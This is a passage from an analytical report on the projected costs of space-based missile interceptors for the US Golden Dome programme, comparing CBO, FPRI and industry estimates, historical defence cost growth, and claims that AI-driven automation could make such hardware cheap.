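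The boldest advocates' cost forecasts, such as Wood's $100,000 interceptor, can't be scored because nobody built the hardware. The same is true of the critics' forecast of a $1 trillion defence.

Even a good independent estimate helps only if officials use it. GAO's *Case Studies 1, 14* describes a review of six space programmes whose original estimates were too optimistic about how mature the technology was, how stable funding would be and how much reusing older designs would save. The Air Force sometimes had more realistic estimates in these areas but did not use them.

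### Why the first estimate is usually too low

McNicol attributes about 21 percentage points of the 37% average to unrealistic assumptions in the original baseline, another 12 to later decisions (mostly to buy more capability), and no more than about 4 to poor management and outside events. The split is approximate because he applies proportions from a Pentagon database to his own sample.

Changed requirements therefore explain about a third of the growth, and the buyer got something for that money. Most of the rest arose because the original estimates were too low, though the Pentagon did not necessarily waste the money. McNicol compares some programmes to a contract for a Cadillac with a budget for a Chevrolet, where the Cadillac might have cost nearly as much even if the budget had been honest.

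The reasons officials accepted such estimates are hard to trace. A 2009 law required the Pentagon to investigate whenever a major programme's unit cost grew by at least 50%, and over the next five years analysts published studies of 14 programmes. *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs (Revised)* (McNicol, 2022) notes that the analysts could seldom get beyond immediate causes, such as an unrealistic schedule, to explain why someone had approved it. Kim and colleagues found no study that had established the causes of cost growth in space programmes.

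McNicol attributes low estimates to competition for limited funds, which gives programme managers a reason to make their projects look cheap. They can be unrealistic about how little an aircraft will weigh, how many the Pentagon will buy each year, or how much an innovation such as computer-aided design will save. Senior officials may accept these estimates because they would otherwise have to cancel or delay something else.

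If he is right, estimates should be worse when budgets are tight. Data on 156 completed programmes fit this prediction:

| Period of approval | Average growth, approved in lean years | Average growth, approved in generous years |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–1986 | 46% | 18% |
| 1987–2009 | 37% | 2% |

The 2% average also shows that large overruns are not inevitable. But the evidence for McNicol's explanation is weaker than the table suggests. After he allows for other factors, the effect of tight budgets is about 23 percentage points, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. His model explains only a quarter of the variation between programmes.

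His 2018 study also found that programmes approved in lean years had fairly low cost growth if they finished in lean years too. Most of the growth was in programmes that continued into a period of generous budgets. Managers may have used the new money to cover costs that had been underestimated from the start, or to add features they could not afford earlier.

**Low bids.** In the 1960s the Pentagon had companies compete for a single fixed-price contract covering development, production and usually some maintenance. The contracts were meant to hold companies to their promises, but average cost growth in the second half of the decade was about 74%. Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard abandoned these contracts in 1969 and discouraged fixed prices for development. He also required more work to reduce technical risk before full development began.

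Average growth then fell by half, mainly because fewer programmes had very large overruns. McNicol attributes a substantial part of the improvement to the change in contracts. A company can offer a fixed price without knowing how to build the product, and competition gives it a reason to be optimistic.

Packard's reforms also support immature technology as an explanation, but he changed the contracts and the technical reviews together, so their effects are hard to separate. RAND's *Program Characteristics That Contribute to Cost Growth* compared six programmes that had extreme cost growth with four that had little. The six tended to be larger, more complex and more technically difficult, but ten programmes are too few to show which of these characteristics mattered most.

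The satellite programmes of the 1990s are more directly relevant to cheap space weapons. Kim and colleagues found that the programmes' managers had introduced immature technology and been too optimistic about using commercial practices and standards in military spacecraft. The resulting problems led to redesign, rework and extra tests. Programmes still often start before their technology is mature. According to GAO, this was true of 18 of the 40 that entered a faster Pentagon acquisition process between 2018 and 2025.

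### How cuts in quantity raise the price

When a weapon costs more than expected, the Pentagon often buys fewer. The fixed cost of development is then spread over fewer units, and the manufacturer has less chance to learn how to build them more cheaply, so each one costs more. That can lead the Pentagon to cut its order again.

McNicol's rule of thumb is that production costs about five times as much as development. Suppose the Pentagon plans to buy 100 items on a 90% learning curve, and both development and production turn out to cost 46% more than expected. If it cuts the order to 68, the program is still 12% over budget. It can afford only 57 items, and each costs 75% more than planned, including its share of development.

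The Air Force planned to buy 132 B-2 stealth bombers and ended up with 21, though the end of the Cold War was also a major reason for the cut. In 2021 GAO attributed the most dramatic cost changes in major programmes to changes in the quantity ordered.

SBIRS shows why this effect needs to be separated from other causes. The estimated cost of its main development contract rose from $2.3 billion in 1996 to about $5 billion in 2001, in 2013 dollars, even though the Air Force had moved three of the five main satellites out of the contract. Kim and colleagues attribute most of the growth up to 2006 to technical problems. The smaller order would have raised the cost of each satellite, but it cannot explain the increase in the contract's total cost.

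Quantity cuts are particularly damaging to a constellation. An air force that planned for 100 aircraft can still use 57, but if a missile defence needs 20 interceptors within reach at all times, 57% of the planned constellation would provide only about 11. McNicol's averages also correct for quantity, so they exclude the rise in cost per item when a buyer cuts its order.

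## What would space-based interceptors cost now?

The number of interceptors a constellation needs depends largely on how far each one can fly before a missile's motors burn out. Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published a formula for this in 1990, while arguing for Brilliant Pebbles. In September 2026, FPRI applied it to present-day missile threats from North Korea, China and Russia.

### From missiles to satellites

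The formula compares two areas. One is the band of the Earth that the interceptors fly over, from the highest latitude they defend to the same latitude in the other hemisphere. The other is the circle that one interceptor can cover in the time available. Dividing the band by the circle gives the absentee ratio:

absentee ratio = 4R² × sin L ÷ [v × (burn time − release time) + r]²

R is the Earth's radius (6,378 kilometres), L is the highest latitude defended, v is the interceptor's speed, and r is the radius of the missiles' launch area. Release time is the delay between the missile's launch and the interceptor firing its rocket. In that time the defender has to detect the launch, judge it to be a threat and choose an interceptor. The size of the constellation is the ratio multiplied by the number of missiles launched together and by the number of shots wanted at each.

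FPRI's North Korean case uses a base with room for about four mobile launchers. The missiles burn for 100 seconds, and each interceptor leaves 30 seconds after launch at 4 kilometres a second. In the remaining 70 seconds it can fly 280 kilometres, so it can cover a circle of about 250,000 square kilometres. The interceptors orbit over the band between 42.9° north, the northern edge of North Korea, and 42.9° south, which has an area of about 348 million square kilometres. The absentee ratio, the number of interceptors needed in orbit to keep one within range, is therefore 1,411, and one shot at each of four missiles requires 5,646 interceptors. Two shots at each would require about 11,300, more than the number of Starlink satellites in orbit.

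North Korea may not be able to build a missile that burns out in 100 seconds. FPRI chose that figure to show how much burn time matters, and mentions that American officials timed an existing North Korean missile, the Hwasong-15, at 289 seconds. With that burn time, the formula gives only about 410 interceptors for the same four missiles. An attacker that could cut the burn time from 289 to 100 seconds by changing the missile's motors would therefore force the defender to deploy about 14 times as many interceptors.

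Release time also has a large effect. The American Physical Society assumed in a 2003 study that clouds could hide a missile until it had climbed to 7 kilometres, which takes 30 seconds for a solid-fuelled missile and 45 seconds for a liquid-fuelled one. It added 15 to 20 seconds to work out where the missile was heading. The National Research Council made the same assumptions in its 2012 study, with an interceptor that flew at 5 kilometres a second.

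FPRI infers, plausibly it seems, that CBO's 2026 estimate assumed a release time of only about 15 seconds. CBO's satellites would fly in near-polar orbits, according to *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, so they would pass over nearly every latitude. With a 15-second release, a three-minute burn and an interceptor speed of 4 kilometres a second, the formula gives an absentee ratio of about 370, close to CBO's 390. A 45-second release would increase CBO's constellation from 7,800 satellites to about 11,700. But a 15-second release would leave people almost no time to decide whether to fire, and the system might fire at a peaceful space launch.

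A faster interceptor covers a larger circle but needs a much bigger rocket motor. FPRI uses a method developed by the physicist David Wright to estimate the weight of the satellite, including the "life jacket" that keeps the interceptor working in orbit. The satellite would weigh 715 kilograms if the interceptor flew at 4 kilometres a second, 1,835 kilograms at 6, and 5,420 kilograms at 8. In the North Korean case, doubling the speed from 4 to 8 kilometres a second cuts the constellation to 1,413 satellites but raises its initial cost from $24 billion to $34 billion. At 6 kilometres a second the initial cost is $23 billion, slightly less than at 4, but only because FPRI assumes that a faster interceptor costs no more to make.

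### The current estimates

In May 2025, President Trump put the cost of the whole of Golden Dome at $175 billion, and by March 2026 the Pentagon had raised that to $185 billion. Neither figure came with a number of interceptors. The estimates below cover only the interceptors.

| Estimate | Attack assumed | Satellites in orbit | Price of each | Launch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, 2025 | Limited | Several designs | – | Updated for cheaper rockets | $161–542 billion over 20 years |
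| CBO, May 2026 | 10 missiles, two shots at each | 7,800 | $22 million | $500 a kilogram | $743 billion over 20 years |
| Booz Allen Hamilton, 2025 | – | 2,000 | Under $12 million, with development | $700,000 a satellite | About $25 billion |
| FPRI, North Korea | 4 missiles, one shot at each | 5,646 | $1.3 million | $4,200 a kilogram | $24 billion, then $4.9 billion a year |
| FPRI, China | 110 missiles, one shot at each | 27,319 | $1.3 million | $4,200 a kilogram | $118 billion, then $23.5 billion a year |
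| FPRI, Russia | 34 missiles, one shot at each | 2,646 | $1.3 million | $4,200 a kilogram | $11 billion, then $2.3 billion a year |

The FPRI rows assume a speed of 4 kilometres a second and a 30-second release. The Russian constellation is small partly because the interceptors have an extra 100 seconds after the missile's motors stop. By then many of the missile's warheads would have separated, so the defence would let many more warheads through.

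C4ISRNET (2025) reports that CBO produced its 2025 estimate for senators by updating the National Research Council's study and its own *Alternatives for Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2004). Even with launch costs 90% lower than in the early 2000s, the estimate still ranged from $161 billion to $542 billion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options*. None of the designs in these studies was meant to stop a full Russian or Chinese attack.

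CBO's 2026 estimate assumes an even lower launch price of $500 a kilogram, which depends on Starship or another new heavy rocket. That is about a tenth of what the Space Force agreed to pay in July. At $500 a kilogram, launch accounts for less than 5% of the interceptor layer's cost, TWZ reports, so free launch would save less than $37 billion of the layer's $743 billion cost.

FPRI makes nearly the opposite assumptions. It uses today's list price for a Falcon 9, so launching a 715-kilogram satellite costs $3 million. But it prices the satellite itself at only $1.3 million, based on a 1991 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles that nobody tested in a factory. Launch is about 70% of the combined cost. FPRI calls its interceptor price a best case for the defender and does not expect anyone to achieve it. At CBO's price of $22 million, the first set of satellites for the Chinese case would cost about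 $600 billion instead of $118 billion.

The dispute is mostly about the cost of manufacturing the satellites. Cutting the price of each of CBO's 30,000 satellites from $22 million to $1.3 million would save about $620 billion. Launching them at the Space Force's July price would add about $100 billion to CBO's estimate if each weighed 715 kilograms, or about $250 billion if each weighed 1,835 kilograms.

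### The Booz Allen proposal

Booz Allen Hamilton, a defence consultancy, calls its plan Brilliant Swarms. FPRI reports that the satellites would weigh 40 to 80 kilograms each, and that a company executive expected to put 100 into orbit for $70 million. At that price, launching all 2,000 would cost $1.4 billion. The remaining $23.6 billion of the $25 billion total works out at $11.8 million a satellite, but it also covers development, so the cost of making one more would be lower.

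Wright thinks these satellites would have to be much heavier. He estimates that the kill vehicle would weigh 95 kilograms with its fuel, not counting the rocket motor and life jacket. If each satellite weighed 715 kilograms, launching 2,000 of them would cost about $6 billion at the list price. That is four times the launch cost the company expects, but it would raise the total cost by less than a fifth.

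The number of satellites is a bigger limitation. With CBO's absentee ratio of 390, a constellation of 2,000 would have about five interceptors within reach of a launch site, enough for two shots at each of two missiles. If the satellites lasted five years, the operator would also need about 8,000 of them over two decades. The total is therefore low partly because it buys a smaller defence. Booz Allen also has an interest in the outcome, since MeriTalk reports that it is one of the twelve companies that won prototype agreements.

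### What similar hardware costs

No one has bought a space-based interceptor, but the Pentagon has bought kill vehicles, complete interceptors and missile-tracking satellites.

| Hardware | What the price covers | Price of each |
|---|---|---|
| CE-II kill vehicle, for the Ground-Based Interceptor | The kill vehicle only | $39 million in 2010, about $60 million today |
| SM-3 Block IIA | A complete interceptor, launched from a ship or from land | About $27 million before fiscal 2025, $29.9 million in fiscal 2027 |
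| NFIRE, launched in 2007 | A missile-watching satellite, without an interceptor | $65 million, about $113 million today |
| SDA tracking satellites, July 2026 | One of 36 satellites, without an interceptor | $49 million |
| CBO's space-based interceptor | A complete satellite with its interceptor | $22 million |

The SDA price comes from a $1.75 billion award that the U.S. Space Force announced in July. The other prices for purchased hardware are from FPRI.

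The Ground-Based Interceptors that defend the United States are kept in silos in Alaska and California. Their kill vehicle is expensive partly because the Pentagon bought so few. The Pentagon began developing a replacement that would be easier to produce, but cancelled it in 2019 because of technical problems. It then began the Next Generation Interceptor programme. In 2021 the Pentagon's independent cost office estimated that programme would cost $17.7 billion for 31 interceptors, or about $570 million each, including development and upkeep.

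The SM-3 IIA is a better comparison because it has been in production for years. Its price has risen about 11% from its level before fiscal 2025, so recent production has not made it noticeably cheaper. That price covers the whole interceptor, and the kill vehicle alone would cost less. But a space-based interceptor also needs a rocket motor and a satellite that can keep it ready in orbit for five years.

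NFIRE, an experimental satellite built for the Missile Defense Agency, was supposed to fire a small projectile at a warhead. The agency removed the projectile after critics called it a step towards weapons in space. NFIRE's cost is a poor guide to the price of a mass-produced interceptor, because NFIRE was a single experimental spacecraft that carried several other instruments.

Some interceptors are much cheaper. The Patriot system's PAC-3 MSE, which also destroys its target by collision, costs about $4 million. Lockheed Martin makes several hundred a year and plans to increase that to about 2,000. But the PAC-3 is a short-range weapon that steers partly with fins, which need air, and crews can take a faulty one out of its launcher. Its price makes it more believable that a space-based interceptor could cost less than $22 million, but does not show that it could.

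CBO's $22 million is the lowest price in the table, so CBO seems to have already assumed a large saving from mass production.

### Working the learning curve backwards

A learning curve can show what CBO's average implies about the first interceptor off the production line. For a long run of N items, the average cost is approximately

average cost = C1 × N^(−b) ÷ (1 − b)

where C1 is the first-unit cost and b is about 0.152 for a 90% progress ratio and 0.234 for 85%. CBO did not publish its estimate in this form. The calculation only asks which first-unit costs would be consistent with a given average.

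| Average cost | Number made | First unit at 90% | First unit at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22 million (CBO) | 30,000 | $89 million | $189 million |
| $11.8 million (Booz Allen) | 2,000 | $32 million | $54 million |
| $2 million | 30,000 | $8 million | $17 million |

A first-unit cost of $89 million seems reasonable, since the CE-II kill vehicle costs about $60 million today, which would leave $29 million for the motor, the life jacket and assembly. If CBO's figure is too high, the most likely reason is that unit costs would fall faster than a 90% learning curve implies. With the same first-unit cost and an 85% curve, the average cost per satellite would fall to about $10 million, and the 30,000 satellites would cost about $310 billion. The spacecraft guideline for long production runs is 85%, but that figure is extrapolated from much shorter runs.

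Booz Allen's first satellite would have to cost less than the table shows, because the $11.8 million includes development. On a 90% learning curve, the first satellite would cost about as much as a single SM-3 IIA interceptor.

An average of $2 million is much harder to reach. With a progress ratio of 90%, the first interceptor would have to cost $8 million, about a quarter of the price of an SM-3 IIA. If the first one cost $89 million, the progress ratio would have to be about 75% across all 30,000 satellites. The L-1011 airliner did better, at 70%, but only for its first 112 aircraft.

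Mass production alone would not realistically bring the average cost down to $2 million either. If the first satellite cost $89 million and production followed a 90% learning curve, the average would reach $2 million only after about 200 billion satellites. With a $189 million first satellite and an 85% curve, it would take about 800 million. A $2 million interceptor therefore needs a design that is cheap from the start, as Falcon 9's was.

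Competition makes the target a little harder to reach. If two companies each built half of the satellites, the average cost per satellite would be about 11% higher on a 90% learning curve. At CBO's price, that would add more than $70 billion to the cost of 30,000 satellites. But a rival might save the Pentagon more than that by offering a lower price, as York did for SDA.

### The Pentagon's objections

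Guetlein rejected CBO's estimate soon after its release. "They're not estimating what we're building," he said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO’s Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate*. He argued that CBO had relied on early-2000s technology suited to defending small areas, and that defending a whole country needs a different architecture. He also said CBO had not consulted his office, but CBO says it asked for briefings and the Pentagon refused.

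Guetlein could well be right about the architecture. CBO's plan includes 35 regional sites with radars and shorter-range interceptors, which he may not intend to build. According to the Arms Control Association, he said in September that Golden Dome's priority was defending against an attack by a "rogue nation" or one meant to kill the country's leaders. The president's order was much broader, calling for a defence against Russia and China as well.

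But a smaller mission would not necessarily need fewer space-based interceptors. CBO had already sized that layer to counter only ten missiles from a regional power such as North Korea. The first 7,800 satellites would cost $172 billion, nearly all of Guetlein's $185 billion budget. Todd Harrison, a defence budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, says there is "no way" to field a relevant constellation within that budget, according to ISS Tracker's *Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion price tag for Golden Dome*.

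Defense One (2026) reports that removing the space-based interceptors would cut CBO's total from $1.2 trillion to $448 billion. That is still more than twice the Pentagon's figure, but it covers 20 years instead of ten and includes weapons that the Pentagon might buy through other budgets. These differences could explain much of the remaining gap.

Guetlein also said that interceptors at CBO's price of $22 million would not meet his programme's affordability targets. He hasn't published those targets, but he has told companies to simplify their designs and expects AI and new manufacturing methods to help. In April he told Congress that he did not know whether the interceptors could be affordable in large numbers. Defense One's *Space-based missile defense may cost too much* (2026) quotes him as saying, "If we cannot do it affordabl[y] we will not go into production." Aviation Week's *Golden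 Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* concludes that the interceptors are no longer an intrinsic part of the programme.

His position is more cautious than the SDI forecasts, because he has not promised a price. It also makes Golden Dome's budget harder to judge, because the Pentagon could stay near $185 billion without delivering the interceptors the president ordered.

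### The case for building them

Supporters mostly argue that the threat has grown and the technology has caught up. Stone (2026) writes in *A response to the opponents of space-based interceptors in Golden Dome* that America "may finally have both the technology and political will". General Chance Saltzman, then head of the Space Force, said in 2025 that he was "pretty convinced" American industry could solve the technical problems, according to TWZ.

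Space-based interceptors also have military advantages that could justify a high price. They can hit a missile during its boost phase, before it releases its warheads and decoys, which a silo-based interceptor in Alaska cannot do. Russia says its new Sarmat missile can fly over the South Pole and avoid most American radars and interceptors. FPRI, which opposes the constellation, accepts that orbiting interceptors could make that route harder to use.

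Supporters can point to hardware already in mass production. By outside estimates, a Starlink satellite costs about $1,000 a kilogram. At that rate, a 205-kilogram life jacket would cost about $200,000. Adding an interceptor at the price of a PAC-3 brings the total to roughly $4 million before launch. At that price, 30,000 would cost about $130 billion over 20 years, which the United States could probably afford.

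This comparison leaves out much of what makes military satellites expensive. SpaceX was already mass-producing Starlinks when it charged SDA $37 million each for tracking satellites. A space-based interceptor would also have to find a fast-moving missile or receive the missile's position from other satellites. CBO's plan includes a separate layer of sensor satellites that would cost about $90 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs*. Still, NASA's first estimates for Falcon 9 were too high by a factor of six to thirteen. If CBO's $22 million estimate were too high by the same factor, the actual cost would be about $2–4 million.

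### The case against

Critics reply that even with cheap interceptors, the defender would have to spend far more than the attacker. Over 20 years, CBO's layer would cost about $74 billion for each of the ten missiles it could engage. The Air Force's Sentinel, an expensive missile, costs about $214 million with its launch facilities. At that price, countering an eleventh missile would cost the defender about $350 for every dollar the attacker spent on it.

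Paul Nitze's condition for SDI was that this ratio be below 1. Covering one more missile for 20 years takes about 3,000 satellites, so to meet the condition, each would have to cost less than about $70,000, including launch. Even Lowell Wood's $100,000 interceptor, or $282,000 in today's money, would cost four times that limit. The calculation applies only to missiles launched at about the same time from the same region. Different satellites would be in reach of missiles launched from another continent.

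A rich country might accept an unfavourable cost ratio against a poor adversary. CBO's interceptor layer would cost an average of $37 billion a year, a little over half of the $68 billion that Trump requested for other missile defence in fiscal 2027. North Korea probably could not keep adding missiles indefinitely, but Russia and China could, and both already have far more than ten.

Attackers can also shorten their missiles' burn time, which is cheaper than building more missiles. FPRI cites an estimate by Richard Garwin, a physicist who opposed Brilliant Pebbles, that a missile could burn out in 100 seconds if it weighed 5% more. If interceptors are released 30 seconds after launch, cutting the burn time from 190 seconds to 100 would require about five times as many of them. A 1980s report to an SDI advisory panel suggested that a missile carrying up to 20% less could burn out in 60 seconds,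 which would require about 28 times as many interceptors as a 190-second burn.

The attacker could also shoot at the satellites. A 1990 study from Livermore, Wood's own laboratory, estimated that small ground-launched weapons would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended pebbles. The anti-satellite weapons that Russia and China have tested are probably much more expensive than those in that study. But a defence with a very short release time would also be vulnerable to decoys. FPRI suggests that China could regularly launch cheap research rockets that looked like missiles and use up the interceptors.

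CBO's alternative is ground-based interceptors, which can last 20 years or more instead of needing replacement every five. ISS Tracker reports that a field of 60 would cost about $15 billion to build and $410 million a year to run, or $23 billion over two decades. If the defender fired four interceptors at each missile, one field could engage 15 missiles for about a thirtieth of the cost of the orbiting layer. But the missiles would already have released their warheads and decoys, so each might present many targets.

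The Arms Control Association considers cost secondary to its concern that strategic missile defence will worsen an arms race with Russia and China. A worsening arms race would keep raising the defender's costs even if each interceptor became cheaper.

### The prototype contracts

The Space Force has given twelve companies 20 agreements worth up to $3.2 billion to develop interceptor prototypes. The twelve include established contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, as well as SpaceX and Anduril. The companies pay for the prototypes themselves and compete for prizes at four stages.

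Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (2026) reports Guetlein's description of the gates that contractors must pass. Gate 1 covered designs and component tests, and all twelve companies passed it in August. For Gate 2, they have to build hardware that can go into space. Gate 3 tests whether it works there, and Gate 4 tests whether it works with the rest of Golden Dome. Guetlein will decide whether the interceptors are affordable enough to produce only after Gate 4.

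The next step is Gate 2 in December 2026, with flight tests due to begin in 2027 and continue into 2028. Each team that passes will receive $126 million, and the first will get another $40 million, according to the Arms Control Association. These are modest sums for developing a new weapon, and the Association's *Space Force Seeks Space Interceptor Prototypes* (2025) reports that people in the industry were sceptical about the prizes when the Space Force proposed them. A company would invest mainly in the hope of a large production order, which might never come.

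The Space Force wants to demonstrate an "initial capability" in 2028, but the competition's plan schedules no interception until June 2029. Successful designs could go into production from 2030, ExecutiveGov reports. Until then there will be no production price to compare with CBO's $22 million. The companies are funding their own prototypes, so the tests may also reveal little about what the hardware costs them.

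Golden Dome's money could run out sooner. In July 2025 Congress provided $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors, part of about $24 billion in extra missile-defence funding. Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026) reports that the programme had committed 90% of its funding by August 2026. Trump asked for about $18 billion more through a special budget bill, but in September Senate majority leader John Thune indicated that the bill was unlikely to pass. Defense Daily reports that Guetlein told reporters Golden Dome "will stop with everything we've already built and delivered" if it doesn't get more money.

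## How is AI-driven automation supposed to make strategic hardware cheap?

General Guetlein is counting partly on AI to make Golden Dome affordable. In March 2026 he said the Pentagon would need directed energy (lasers and similar weapons), AI and advanced data processing to "drive down that cost per kill", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Golden Dome Cost Estimate Grows to $185 Billion*. He did not say how much the cost would fall or when.

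Others have made much larger claims. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper, mainly by doing the work of engineers and office staff. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes a much broader change in which robots build more robots and physical output grows very quickly. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses government statistics to estimate how quickly output would grow.

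| Who | When | Size of the claim | Due date | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guetlein | March 2026 | Lower cost per kill, no figure | None | Better AI, lasers and data processing |
| Pimpale | June 2026 | Military hardware about ten times cheaper | Mid-2030s | AI does most engineering and office work |
| Davidson and Hadshar | May 2025 | About ten times the physical output, then a robot population that doubles about yearly | None | AI directs human workers, then robots replace them |
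| Binder | August 2026 | Physical output doubles about yearly | None; the first doubling takes several years | AI can do all human cognitive work |

Of these, only Pimpale gives a price for an orbiting interceptor. Davidson, Hadshar and Binder forecast how much an automated economy could produce, so anyone who cites them as evidence that interceptors will be cheap is making their own inference.

### Cost per kill and new factories

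Cost per kill is the price of one shot multiplied by the number of shots it takes to destroy a target. AI could lower it by reducing the number of shots, even if interceptors got no cheaper. If better sensors and software meant that each missile took one shot instead of two, CBO's constellation would shrink from 7,800 satellites to 3,900, at the same price per satellite. Lasers would instead lower the price of each shot, because firing a laser does not use up an interceptor.

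Anduril, a start-up that is also developing a space-based interceptor, wants its $1 billion Ohio plant, Arsenal-1, to raise the company's output from hundreds of systems a year to tens of thousands, according to Sacra's *Anduril Pursues Vertical Integration*. The plant's first product is the Fury, an uncrewed jet designed to fly alongside Air Force fighters. Anduril had planned to start production in July 2026 but was ready in March, Defense One's *Anduril* (2026) reported. The first finished aircraft left the line on 27 July, according to Quwa's *Anduril Rolls First Ohio-Built FQ-44A Fury Off the Arsenal-1 Line* (2026). The line can make 50 aircraft a year with one shift and 150 with three, but Anduril told Inside Unmanned Systems that capacity is not the same as orders.

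Arsenal-1, where Anduril builds the AI-piloted Fury, has so far relied on human workers rather than AI-driven automation. "You're not going to see a bunch of robotics," a company representative said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026). Anduril expected to employ about 250 people there by the end of 2026 and more than 4,000 over the next decade, according to Reuters' *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days* (2026). DroneXL (2026) attributes the Fury's lower cost to aluminium instead of titanium, composite methods from boatbuilding, and an existing business-jet engine.

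### A $100,000 interceptor

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, does not rely on robots. He argues that aerospace companies spend much of their money on office work, which AI could largely do by the mid-2030s if it keeps improving. His examples are two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly:

| Spending | Share of total | What AI could do, in Pimpale's view |
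|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Most of it, apart from fuel, test sites and hardware |
| Sales and administration | 21–22% | Almost all of it |
| Production and launch | 31–51% | Some engineering, but not welding, assembly or materials |

If AI eliminated the first two kinds of spending, the companies would still spend 31–51% as much as before. To cut their total spending tenfold, they would also have to cut production and launch costs by roughly 70–80%.

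Pimpale expects some of that saving to come from suppliers. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference is the cost of engineering and testing, which the maker has to recover from a small number of sales. He expects even larger savings on military products, because contractors have to do more paperwork and hire people with security clearances.

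However, a large order would already spread the cost of engineering and testing over many more units. Star trackers for 30,000 interceptors would probably be much cheaper than $100,000 each even if people did all the design work. The savings from AI and mass production therefore overlap, and multiplying them together would count some of them twice.

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates the price of orbiting interceptors. He starts from a 1988 estimate of $1.6 billion for several thousand Brilliant Pebbles, or $0.9–1.5 million each in today's money. He then guesses that mass production and AI would reduce the price to between $50,000 and $200,000 each. At $100,000 each, 100,000 interceptors would cost $10 billion. Launching them would cost another $10 billion if each weighed a tonne and Starship could launch them for $100 a kilogram.

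Lowell Wood also forecast a $100,000 interceptor in 1988, so after inflation Pimpale's price is about a third of Wood's. CBO's figure of $22 million is 220 times Pimpale's. At the Space Force's July price of about $5,100 a kilogram, launching the constellation would cost $510 billion. The $20 billion covers only the first set of interceptors. Pimpale is more cautious than CBO about how many interceptors are needed. He allows for as many as 10,000 in orbit for each missile, while CBO's figures imply 780.

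Pimpale expects the cost of a ground-based interceptor to fall from $70 million to $3 million. But each interceptor also needs a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials, on which he thinks AI would save little. The combined cost would therefore fall from $91 million to $24 million, a less than fourfold reduction. He suggests keeping several interceptors in one battery to share the construction cost.

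Pimpale thinks these prices would let a country with a lead in AI attack a rival's nuclear forces first and use cheap interceptors to stop the few missiles that survived. The rival could not build more missiles as cheaply, so it would fall further behind. But with launch included, each of Pimpale's orbiting interceptors would cost $200,000, still nearly three times the limit of about $70,000 that Nitze's condition sets under CBO's assumptions.

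Pimpale considers mass production the main uncertainty, because it depends on practical knowledge that people in factories may never have written down. He allows three to five years to build the defence once AI is good enough.

### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to transform physical work as well. In what they call a rough research note, they describe an industrial explosion in three stages.

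In the first, AI directs human workers. It might advise each worker while watching through cameras, reorganise factories, and coordinate large projects. The best manual workers today produce up to twice as much as the average, and the best companies about three times as much. Davidson and Hadshar assume AI could bring everyone close to those levels. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI might also move into manual work, doubling the number of manual workers. Together, these gains would multiply output by twelve (2 × 3 × 2), which they round to ten.

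They give no date for this tenfold increase, though they think it could in principle happen quite quickly. It would not make goods ten times cheaper, because doubling the workforce increases output without reducing the labour needed per item. By their figures, that labour would fall about sixfold. The cost of materials might fall much less.

In the second stage, robots do all the physical work, including making more robots. No single robot would have to copy itself, as long as a group of factories could together make every part. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways:

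- In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half the worth of their buildings and equipment. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
- A humanoid robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories in a hurry would raise the cost and lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, but cheap AI engineering might bring it back to about one.

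These are rough estimates, and at one point Davidson and Hadshar give the initial doubling time as "a few years" instead of about one. For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. In the third stage, very small machines might double in days or weeks, a limit Davidson and Hadshar infer from how fast fruit flies and rats reproduce.

They think a country that led in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss how a country with an economy twice the size of its rival's might gain the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology. Such a lead could make the country dominant even if its weapons remained expensive.

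### Doubling output every year

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, assumes only one new technology, artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control machines, as people already do when they operate underwater vehicles remotely. The machines need not be expensive. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

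At present, building more factories is of limited use without more people to staff them. If robots did the work, an economy could reinvest much more of its output, and its growth would depend on how quickly machines could make more machines. Binder estimates this from input–output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry uses. He solves for all the industries together, but the calculation resembles a simple formula:

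growth rate = (annual output − materials used up − replacement of worn-out equipment) ÷ value of equipment

If $100 worth of machines could make an extra $56 worth each year, and those machines immediately began making more, the total would double in about 1.2 years. In his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder adds costs one at a time. His growth rates imply these doubling times:

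| Costs added at each step | Equipment used as much as today | Equipment used around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None; labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Part of output goes to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

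Binder also considers redesigning production for robots instead of people. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he estimates that this could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months with existing technology alone.

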